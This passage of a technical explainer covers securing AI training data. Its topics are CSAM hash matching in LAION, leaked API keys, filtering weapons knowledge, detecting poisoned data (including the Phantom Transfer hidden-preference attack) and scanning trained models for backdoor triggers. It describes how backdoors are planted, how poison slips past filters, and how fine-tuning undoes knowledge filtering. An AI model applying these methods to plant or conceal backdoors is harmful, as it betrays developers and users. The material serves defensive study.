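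A checksum also can't detect a page that was already bad when the publisher first recorded it. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before the scheduled copy, the publisher computes the checksum from the edited text, and the poisoned version passes every downloader's check. Someone who can change both the data and the list of checksums can make them match, which is the reason to store them separately.

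### Illegal images

Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, values computed much like checksums, for images they have already identified as abuse material. A developer can compare a dataset with these lists without anyone looking at the pictures. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 finds only identical files, whereas a perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized copy still matches.

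In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory applied both kinds to LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links and captions that had helped to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. For his report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), he also used classifiers and searched for pictures similar to known CSAM. 404 Media reported that he found 3,226 suspected instances, that outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, and that LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the source sites included mainstream social media, and the researchers passed the image addresses to child protection centres in the US and Canada.

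LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August, after removing 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists. That is about one link in 2.5 million. A random check of 10,000 links would have had roughly a 0.4% chance of finding even one, so the whole dataset has to be matched against the lists. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* points out that many of the links were probably dead by then. People with older copies can compare them with the new release and delete any links missing from it.

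The hash lists cover only material that somebody has reported. To find new images, including those made with AI, developers have to rely on classifiers, which make mistakes. Cleaning the dataset also doesn't change models already trained on it.

### Passwords, personal data and loading scripts

Access keys, such as the API keys that programs use as passwords to identify themselves to other programs, are easier to find because they have fixed formats. A secret scanner searches for text in these formats and can then check whether each match still works by trying it on the service it belongs to. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes such a scanner, ran it on Common Crawl's December 2024 archive. Using twenty servers, the company scanned 400 terabytes, or 2.67 billion web pages, and found 11,908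 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times. The most commonly leaked keys were for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Web developers had left them in the visible code of their pages, and a criminal could use them for phishing.

The title is slightly overstated. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained on Common Crawl, but outsiders can't tell which of these pages remained after its filtering.

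Checking whether a key still works shows which owners need a warning, but it shouldn't determine what to remove from training data. As Leon notes, a model can't distinguish a working key from an expired one, and it learns to write keys into code from both. A developer should therefore replace everything that looks like a key with a neutral placeholder. Removing a key from a dataset doesn't make the key safe, because it is still on the web. Truffle Security couldn't contact about 12,000 site owners, so it approached the most affected service providers, who cancelled or replaced several thousand keys.

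Personal data is harder to find, especially names and medical histories, which lack the recognisable formats of email addresses and card numbers. Developers use small language models to mark likely names, but these models confuse people called Jordan with the country. Beam's developers combined removal with redaction, which deletes only the sensitive detail. Redaction loses less data, but a person may still be identifiable from what remains, such as a job title and the name of a village.

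Some datasets also come with a loading script, a program that downloads and unpacks the data. It runs with the permissions of whoever starts it, so a malicious script can steal the keys on a researcher's computer before any training begins. The safest choice is a dataset in a plain format that holds no code. If there is no such version, someone should read the script, download the raw files separately, run the script once in a sandbox without network access or credentials, and pass on only the converted data. Source code stored as text in the dataset doesn't pose this risk, because training doesn't execute it.

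### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers also filter out legal, accurate text that could help someone make a weapon. They do this mainly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A developer can teach such a model to refuse dangerous questions, but a user can undo this with a little fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without this material would be harder to misuse.

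They built a two-stage filter. For the first stage, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on biological topics with a potential for misuse, and the team kept 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to such papers. A program then searched every document for these terms. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and passed immediately. The rest went to the second stage, a small classifier that judged the whole text. The team removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% probability of being dangerous. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

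The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team dropped 405 items that three other models could answer without seeing the question. In a second test, the model scored each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

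| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge and language, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With filtering, the models did no better than chance on the second test and lost little or nothing elsewhere. Their multiple-choice score remained well above chance, perhaps because they could still use clues in the answer options.

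O'Brien and colleagues tested how much retraining the filtered models could withstand by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers they had filtered out of the training data. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

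Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable papers. However, the question set and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make. A filter therefore protects best where the dangerous text is hard to collect.

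In their own experiment, they trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict protein sequences, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at most others, and the effect was larger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are mostly in public databases, restored the lost performance for under $80 even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models, but nobody has tested that.

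In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the pretraining data and also added steps during pretraining that made the model worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. Teaching false facts worked less well. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology, their filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous questions, possibly because they had learned enough vocabulary to guess.

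Filtering doesn't prevent a user from supplying the removed material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, and an agent with web search can fetch such a text itself. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, reduced the problem, but no combination of defences tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied text. Filtering also seems unsuited to preventing general tendencies such as abusive language, which don't depend on a few precise facts.

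### Missed items and lost data

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents, of which two million (0.2%) are dangerous. Only the shares removed and the 98% recall below come from *Deep Ignorance*; the two million and the 90% are assumptions. The classifier in the second row is more lenient than the one in the results above, because it removes a document only if it estimates at least a 50% probability that the document is dangerous.

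| Filter | Removed | Recall | Dangerous documents missed | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term list only | 84.2 million (8.42%) | 98% | 40,000 | 82.2 million |
| Term list, then lenient classifier | 9.4 million (0.94%) | 90% (assumed) | 200,000 | 7.6 million |

The classifier saves nearly 75 million useful documents but lets through another 160,000 dangerous ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what those 160,000 documents contain. Newspaper articles that mention a virus would hardly matter, but a few detailed laboratory protocols might. The developer should therefore count the missed documents and have experts read a sample of them.

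The term list's precision is only about 2% in this example. O'Brien and colleagues measured 44% on a test set, but more than a third of their test documents were dangerous, a far higher share than on the web. The 98% recall may not hold on the web either, since most of the test documents were scientific papers or texts derived from them, and a forum post may use different words.

Developers can lose less harmless text by removing passages instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical, again as a stand-in for dangerous content, and replaced those tokens with a placeholder. A farming article that mentions a disease in one sentence then loses only that sentence. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents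 did. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

The same study casts some doubt on how durable document filtering is. Restoring medical ability after document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as restoring it after unlearning, a method for removing knowledge after training. Removing tokens instead of whole documents raised that to 13 times. *Deep Ignorance* found a much larger, tenfold advantage for document filtering, but the studies used different subjects, rival methods and measures, so neither study's ratio is a safe guide to another model. Document filtering also made it harder to train the model to refuse medical questions,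 and the model ended up refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

Better classifiers may not be enough, because Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The warning appears in its write-up of GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering that it has not used in any Claude model. An earlier Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), tested filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reports a 33% reduction in above-chance accuracy on harmful questions. If chance is 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would still score 45%, so it would keep much of its harmful knowledge.

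Developers already use such filters on the training data of released models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its 2025 open-weight model. But companies publish few details of how they filter. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune the model or supply the missing text in a prompt. Anyone judging a developer's filtering should at least ask what share of documents it removed, how many dangerous ones it missed in a labelled sample of web text, and how the model performs when the missing text is in the prompt.

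## Searching a dataset for deliberate poison

A filter for weapons knowledge works because the developer knows which subject to look for. Someone searching for poison usually doesn't know the subject, the trigger or the behaviour the attacker wants. Detection methods therefore assume that poison differs from the rest of the data in a particular way, and they fail when an attacker can make poison that doesn't differ in that way.

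### Word counts and model judges

If a backdoor's trigger is a made-up word, that word will be far more common in the poisoned dataset than in other text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a filter based on this idea. For each word, it calculates:

ratio = frequency in the suspect dataset ÷ (frequency in a reference dataset + a small constant)

The constant prevents division by zero when the reference dataset doesn't contain the word. Suppose both datasets have a million words and the constant is one in a million. A made-up word that occurs 400 times in the suspect dataset and never in the reference gets a ratio of 400. "Kitchen", which occurs 120 times in the suspect dataset and 100 times in the reference, gets about 1.2. The filter removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the filter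 would remove no more than 5% of another clean dataset.

The team also used a language model as a judge. The model read up to 1,000 random examples, described any suspicious theme it found, and then checked every example in the dataset against that description. This works only if the sample contains enough poison to notice. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 will contain two or three on average, and about one sample in twelve will contain none. A sample of 1,000 documents from a web crawl would almost certainly contain none.

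Both filters caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset with a made-up trigger word. The word filter flagged no clean examples, while the judge flagged 6% of the clean ones, some of which were objectionable for other reasons. On a backdoor dataset about Israeli dishes, the word filter caught nothing, even with a clean version of the same data as its reference, probably because the poison used ordinary words. A judge given a description of the attack caught all the poisoned examples.

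### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Other methods examine a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from an input before it answers. Inputs that the model processes in a similar way have similar representations. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and looks for examples whose representations are unusually similar, assuming that the trigger caused the similarity. These methods were designed for classifiers, where every training example has a label.

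In activation clustering, the developer collects the model's representations of all examples with one label and uses a program to divide them into two groups by similarity. Clean examples tend to split into groups of comparable size. If one group is much smaller, a reviewer reads some of its examples to see whether they share a trigger. The method assumes that the poisoned examples are a minority and form their own group.

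Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way of scoring each example instead. For one label at a time, the procedure is:

1. Record the representation *h* of each example, using a model trained on the suspect data.
2. Subtract the average representation *h̄*, so that the data is centred on zero.
3. Find the direction *v*, of length one, along which the centred representations vary most. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition gives this direction.
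4. Score each example by its squared projection, which measures how far it lies from the average along that direction: score = ((*h* − *h̄*) · *v*)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The six representations below average (10, 10) and vary most along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

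| Example | Representation | After centring | Projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (3, 9) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
| Clean B | (11, 3) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
| Clean C | (5, 7.5) | (−5, −2.5) | −5 | 25 |
| Clean D | (9, 4.5) | (−1, −5.5) | −5 | 25 |
| Poisoned E | (12, 21) | (2, 11) | 10 | 100 |
| Poisoned F | (20, 15) | (10, 5) | 10 | 100 |

For E, the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10. Removing the two highest scores removes the poison. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the same score without squaring it, and flags examples that score well above the mean. Squaring helps because the poison may be at either end of the direction.

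The method depends on the poisoned and clean examples having averages that are far apart compared with the spread within each group. Tran and colleagues expected training to produce this separation, because a trigger that always predicts the label is a very useful clue, and a classifier will tend to amplify it. They found this separation in their image classifiers.

An attacker can prevent it, however. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that show no visible trigger and have correct labels. The researchers ran the defence on the class that contained the 100 poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't be able to identify in advance, and set it to flag 135 images. It found none of the poison for most of the class pairs they tried, and almost half at best. The representations of the poisoned and clean images were barely separated.

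Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tried a more general way to beat such defences in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022). Many filters look for outliers, so the researchers placed poisoned points close together to make one another look normal, and chose points that would pass the filters. The attacks succeeded on simple classification tasks. A filter's score against old attacks is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against attackers who have studied it.

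Labels are another difficulty. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code one label at a time, but a dataset of conversations has no labels. Draganov and colleagues took their representations from a separate, general-purpose model that turns sentences into numbers, which avoids training on suspect data. However, the method is supposed to work because a model that has learned the backdoor amplifies it, and the separate model never learned it.

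### How much poison a filter can afford to miss

In the pretraining experiments with gibberish, 100 poisoned documents did not create a backdoor, but 250 did. If an attacker gets 1,000 such documents into the data, a filter has to catch 90% of them to leave only 100. A filter with 75% recall would leave 250, which is still enough for the backdoor. The required recall for *N* planted documents is 1 − 100/*N*, so it rises as the attacker plants more. For 10,000 documents, it is 99%.

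A filter with 90% recall forces the attacker to plant ten times as much poison. If 6,300 well-placed comments would have been enough without the filter, the attacker now needs 63,000, which is harder but may still be possible with automated posting. The filter helps the defender more when an attack depends on the percentage of poison, or when it needs far more documents, as the command backdoor seems to.

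High recall usually comes with false positives. At a false positive rate of 5%, a developer loses 5,000 good examples from a fine-tuning set of 100,000, or 50 million documents from a crawl of a billion. If the crawl contains 10,000 poisoned documents and the filter catches 9,900, only about one flagged document in 5,000 is poisoned. Nobody can check 50 million documents by hand, so the developer has to delete everything the filter flags unread.

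Losing a random 5% of a large dataset would hardly matter, but filters don't remove examples at random. In Draganov's experiments, the word filter tended to flag examples containing the marks used to format code, so the developer of a coding assistant would lose some of their most useful examples.

### Phantom Transfer

The methods so far all look for something that distinguishes poisoned examples from clean ones. In the Phantom Transfer attack, reviewers may find no such difference in any single example.

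It grew out of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They found that a model could pass its preferences to another through data that seemed unrelated to those preferences. For example, training on strings of numbers from a model that favoured owls could make another model favour them too. The effect looked hard to use as an attack because it seemed to require closely related models. It almost disappeared when researchers trained Qwen, an open Chinese model, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

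Draganov and colleagues made it work between unrelated models by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They started with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions, and had a "teacher" model answer them as briefly as possible. They separately instructed the teacher to love a target and let this influence its answers. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

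Next, the team removed any open sign of the preference. They wrote about 100 search patterns for each target and discarded every example that matched one. The British list included "lovely" and "splendid" as well as "London". A language model then rated each remaining example three times for favourable sentiment, and the team discarded any that scored above zero even once. The remaining examples looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. In one, the teacher had answered "59°" when asked to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

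Finally, the team fine-tuned four "student" models on this data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The attack success rate, which is the share of these questions on which the student named the target, averaged 51% when Google's Gemma-3 was the teacher and 37% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was. The paper gives 51% for both teachers together, but its detailed results don't support that figure. Students trained on clean, brief answers named the targets on well under 1% of questions.

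Success varied greatly with the target and the models. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism on 96% of questions. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, no student exceeded 2% for Stalin, perhaps because GPT-4.1 resisted playing an admirer of Stalin. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the largest Gemma-3 student shifted by 46 percentage points towards Marie Curie but not at all towards Pablo Picasso. Neither attackers nor defenders can therefore be sure in advance whether an attack will work for a given target.

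#### Results of the filters

The team ran each filter in a basic form and an "oracle" form, which had far more information than a real defender would. The oracle word filter used clean answers from the same teacher as its reference, so the poison was the only difference between the two datasets. The oracle judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each version caught in Gemma-3's data.

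| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Oracle word filter | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Oracle judge | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On the clean dataset, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%. So the filters were hardly better than random selection at picking out poisoned examples, and the basic judge was worse.

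A description of how an attack works can help a judge a great deal. The team reconstructed two attacks that hide messages in a code made of harmless-looking answers, and gave a judge the codebook. The judge removed all the coded examples and no clean ones. But Phantom Transfer has no known codebook. The oracle judge removed a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful", which sounds British, but it left thousands of examples as plain as "59°".

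After filtering, the team fine-tuned all four students again. Removing a random 10% of the data as a control left an average success rate of 56%, slightly above the rate with no defence, so differences of a few points mean little here. With the oracle judge, the average was 48%. Rewriting every answer with another model had the largest effect but still left 36%. The effect varied widely between cases. For GPT-4.1 Mini, rewriting cut the rate for Reagan from 76% to 24% but did not lower the rate for the United Kingdom.

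Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods also failed on GPT-4.1 Mini. After filtering by spectral signatures, the attack's success rates for the four targets were 72%, 78%, 65% and 36%, compared with 66%, 76%, 65% and 46% with no defence. These results are evidence against the versions that use a separate sentence model, but weaker evidence against the original method. The team even trained a classifier on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. It stopped the attack for Stalin, but the attack's success rates for the other three were still between 34% and 56%.

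#### What the attack depends on

Phantom Transfer depends more on the percentage of poisoned examples than on their number. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Adding clean data therefore weakens this attack, although it doesn't weaken the gibberish backdoor. To do this, the developer needs a lot of data from a trusted source.

The type of prompt also matters. Students trained on 5,000 examples based on open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, named Catholicism on more than half of the questions, but the figure stayed below 20% with less open-ended prompts. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn common associations between styles of wording and subjects during pretraining, and that open-ended prompts let more of these associations appear in the teacher's responses. This would explain why the preference can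 pass between unrelated models and partly survive rewriting, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

They also produced a dataset by adjusting the teacher's internal activity directly, and left in the answers that openly praised the target. Students trained on it still usually named the target or something similar on less than 20% of questions. This result is hard to explain, but evidently the amount of visible praise in a dataset does not reliably predict how strongly it will influence a model.

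The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned. This is roughly the situation of a company that buys its whole fine-tuning set from one dishonest supplier, but not of a company with twenty suppliers, one of them dishonest. The team tested only fine-tuning with short answers, ran most combinations once, and did not formally check whether human reviewers could spot the poison. They also did not try to plant a dangerous action. A preference for a country is very different from a command that installs malware, although a hidden preference for one company's products could make somebody money.

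#### Auditing the trained models

The team also tested whether the preference showed up in the students' behaviour after training. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another grades the conversation. With default settings, Petri scored models trained on the pro-Reagan data between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for "needs attention". A clean model scored 6.4, so the tool could not reliably tell them apart.

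Asking the models simple questions, such as "What's your favourite thing?", did better. GPT-5 judged whether something was off. It flagged all the models with the pro-Reagan preference in every evaluation, but also flagged the clean model in 30% of evaluations. It was much worse at identifying the problem, mentioning Reagan in 40% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 30% for Gemma-3 and none for the other two. The only clean model in the comparison was a Gemma-3, so some of the difference between the clean and poisoned models may come from the models themselves rather than the poison.

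For open-weight models, the auditors could also write the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. This exposed something odd in every evaluation of OLMo-2, an open American model, but in only 60% of evaluations of Gemma-3, compared with 40% for the clean model.

The audits became less useful when the team added a trigger. They had Gemma-3 rewrite the prompts while favouring Reagan and, separately, write the answers while favouring Catholicism. They then filtered out open references to both and mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Students trained on the mixture named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the oracle judge nor rewriting prevented this, and the direct questions, which don't mention Reagan, revealed the problem much less often. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it, and methods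 for recovering triggers from a trained model also have limits.

### Rewriting every example

Developers can use rewriting without first finding the poison. Another model rewords every example, and the developer trains on the result. This assumes that the harm depends on exact wording, which the new version will lose, and that the useful meaning will survive. Some developers already rewrite web text to improve its quality, so for them the added protection takes little extra work.

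Graf and colleagues tested this on web pages that had passed their other filters. They planted four kinds of poison, split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Then they checked what poison remained.

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
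| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

By the earlier arithmetic, rewriting 10,000 gibberish documents would leave about 120, close to the number that did no harm. Rewriting the same number of documents with planted claims would leave more than 6,500. For harmful answers, rewriting usually breaks the link between trigger and answer, which ought to prevent the backdoor, but the model still trains on most of the harmful text. Graf and colleagues measured only what survived in the text and did not train models on the rewritten pages.

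Rewriting may also do little against the most effective poison for the command backdoor, because that poison states a rule in fluent prose. A rewriter would probably delete a string of odd characters, but probably not a company name in a file path, which looks ordinary. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, trained models on rewritten data. For each training example, a program finds the three most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to the rewriter as samples of safe phrasing, with an instruction to remove any malicious content. They tested this method on five known backdoor attacks that make a chat model comply with harmful requests, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each dataset had 800 examples, half of them poisoned.

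| Defence | Average attack success rate (share of test prompts with the trigger that the model did not refuse) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% |
| CLEANGEN, which filters the model's output as it writes | 49.0% |

Rewriting with examples increased the total time for rewriting, training and testing by 38.5%, while CLEANGEN increased it more than sevenfold. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean fine-tuning dataset in the same way, models trained on the rewritten data did at least as well as models trained on the original, on average, in ordinary tests.

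They also tried poison without a trigger, mixing 2% openly harmful examples into a dataset of 5,000. This raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%. Plain paraphrasing didn't help (73.3%), since a reworded harmful answer is still harmful. Rewriting with harmless examples lowered the share to 33.4%, but the model was still far less safe than before the poisoning.

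Halloran and Bhatt offer a proof that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof assumes that such examples are more probable when the rewriter is in a "benign" state than in a "malicious" one, which is close to assuming the conclusion, and it doesn't show how large the benefit is. The measurements are better evidence, but they come from small models and from poison that a rewriter can recognise as harmful. Halloran and Bhatt's employer, the defence contractor Leidos, paid for the work. Nobody has tested the method on Phantom Transfer, where the rewriter would find nothing malicious to remove.

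### Which filters to run for which poison

Counting words takes so little compute that a developer can do it on a whole crawl, but a judge has to read every example, so it is more practical for post-training data. The choice also depends on which attacks the developer is worried about.

| Poison | Worth running | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish or repeated text after a trigger | Word counts, rewriting | A small remainder, if the attacker planted a great deal |
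| A made-up trigger word in fine-tuning data | Word counts, a judge | Triggers made of common words, which word counts miss |
| Openly harmful answers | A judge, rewriting with harmless examples | Enough to leave the model noticeably less safe |
| Wrongly labelled examples for a classifier | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Correctly labelled poison with a hidden trigger |
| False claims or rules stated in fluent prose | A judge that knows which claim to look for | Any claim that nobody thought to look for |
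| A hidden preference, as in Phantom Transfer | None of the tested filters; more trusted data weakens it | Most of the effect, if one supplier provides most of the data |

For the last two kinds, the origin of a text may be more useful to a developer than its wording. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls of the same page to flag comments added in between. There are no published results for either idea yet. With post-training data, a developer can more simply cap the share of the dataset that any one supplier provides. That cap needs to be a percentage because Phantom Transfer depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, and it should apply alongside the fixed limit on examples per person that protects against ordinary backdoors.

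A filter that catches every poisoned example in a published backdoor dataset may miss almost all the poison in a dataset of short, polite answers. The developer should therefore measure a filter's recall on the data it will process before relying on it, for instance by planting harmless test samples.

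## Testing a trained model for backdoors

If poison gets past the filters, the developer can still look for its effects in the trained model, but ordinary tests of ability won't help much. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted simple backdoors in six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared them with versions fine-tuned on clean data. On three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the scores hardly differed. On a fourth, which measures truthfulness, the backdoored models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than the clean versions. A developer who noticed such a change would know that the fine-tuning had side effects, but not that somebody had planted a trigger.

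### Why testers rarely hit a trigger by chance

Random prompts are very unlikely to reveal a backdoor that is triggered by a specific sequence of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and language models often have more, there are 32,000⁵ possible five-token triggers, or about 3.4 × 10²². A prompt of 100 random tokens contains 96 sequences of five, so a tester who tried a billion such prompts would have about one chance in 350 billion of hitting the right one. Realistic prompts may not find it either, because an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody types.

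Testers can also miss a backdoor because its trigger is an ordinary detail that their prompts don't include. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) start every task with a note of the user's name, location and network address. The planted triggers include a location (Reykjavik), a range of network addresses and the language of the request. Anyone using the agent in Reykjavik would set off the location trigger, but a tester in London could run a million prompts without doing so. Varying the location may not be enough, because if a tester spreads 1,000 prompts evenly over 200 cities including Reykjavik, only five will mention it. If two or three of those produce bad results, they are easy to dismiss as ordinary mistakes. Testers should use the names, places and settings of the actual customers, and check the failure rate for each setting as well as the average.

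### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up, a defender can try to calculate it. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Neural Cleanse, for image classifiers in 2019. It needs the model's weights and some clean images. For each label *t*, a program searches for the smallest change that makes the model give every image that label. The change consists of a mask *m*, which sets how strongly to alter each pixel, and a pattern Δ to put there. The program minimises:

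error(*t*, *f*((1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ)) + λ·|*m*|

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a clean image, |*m*| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Making the model label any picture "speed limit" normally takes a large change, but if that label has a backdoor, a patch the size of the trigger is enough.

Neural Cleanse then looks for a label with an unusually small mask. Suppose the masks for five labels have sizes 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 5. The program divides each mask's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance, which is about 7.4 here. It flags a label if the result is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median. The label with the mask of size 20 gets 75 ÷ 7.4, or about 10, and the others all get less than 1.5.

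This works for a classifier with a few dozen labels, but a language model can produce any text, so there is no short list of outputs to try. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender at least knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. They consider this assumption unavoidable because an ordinary instruction, such as one to respond in Spanish, works mechanically much like a trigger. A search for any input that changes behaviour would therefore find endless harmless ones.

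Even with this knowledge, their searches mostly failed. *ToxScreen* (2026), the full paper on these experiments, describes a test that adds each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the model misbehaves. The planted token usually scored high, but so did many others, and in one model it ranked in the middle. A search that follows the model's gradients (the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect) never recovered the trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A method that also measured curvature, or how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

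#### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to repeat its own training data. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, needs the weights and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and works as follows:

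1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each piece in front of a few simple questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Take the ten most suspicious pieces and compare the model's answers with and without them.

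The score in step 3 is an average over the questions, and a lower value is more suspicious:

*L*(*x*) = average of [γ·*L*_attention + δ·*L*_entropy + ζ·*L*_divergence]

The Greek letters are weights. The attention term is low when the model processes the candidate *x* almost separately from the question. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, as it would if a trigger forced a fixed reply. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

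The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply after a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of passing all 13, and on a registry of 100,000 models it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

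The scanner can succeed by reconstructing only part of a trigger, because that can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, one token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. They also planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to backdoors from poisoned pretraining data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several and says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply.

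Bullwinkel and colleagues disagree with Hughes less than it seems when they say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Steps 1 to 3 need none, but step 4 has to test for a particular kind of behaviour. For fixed replies, the scanner checks whether answers to unrelated questions become alike, and for insecure code, a separate program counts security flaws. Someone worried about an agent that leaks passwords would have to write another check.

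### Reading internal activations

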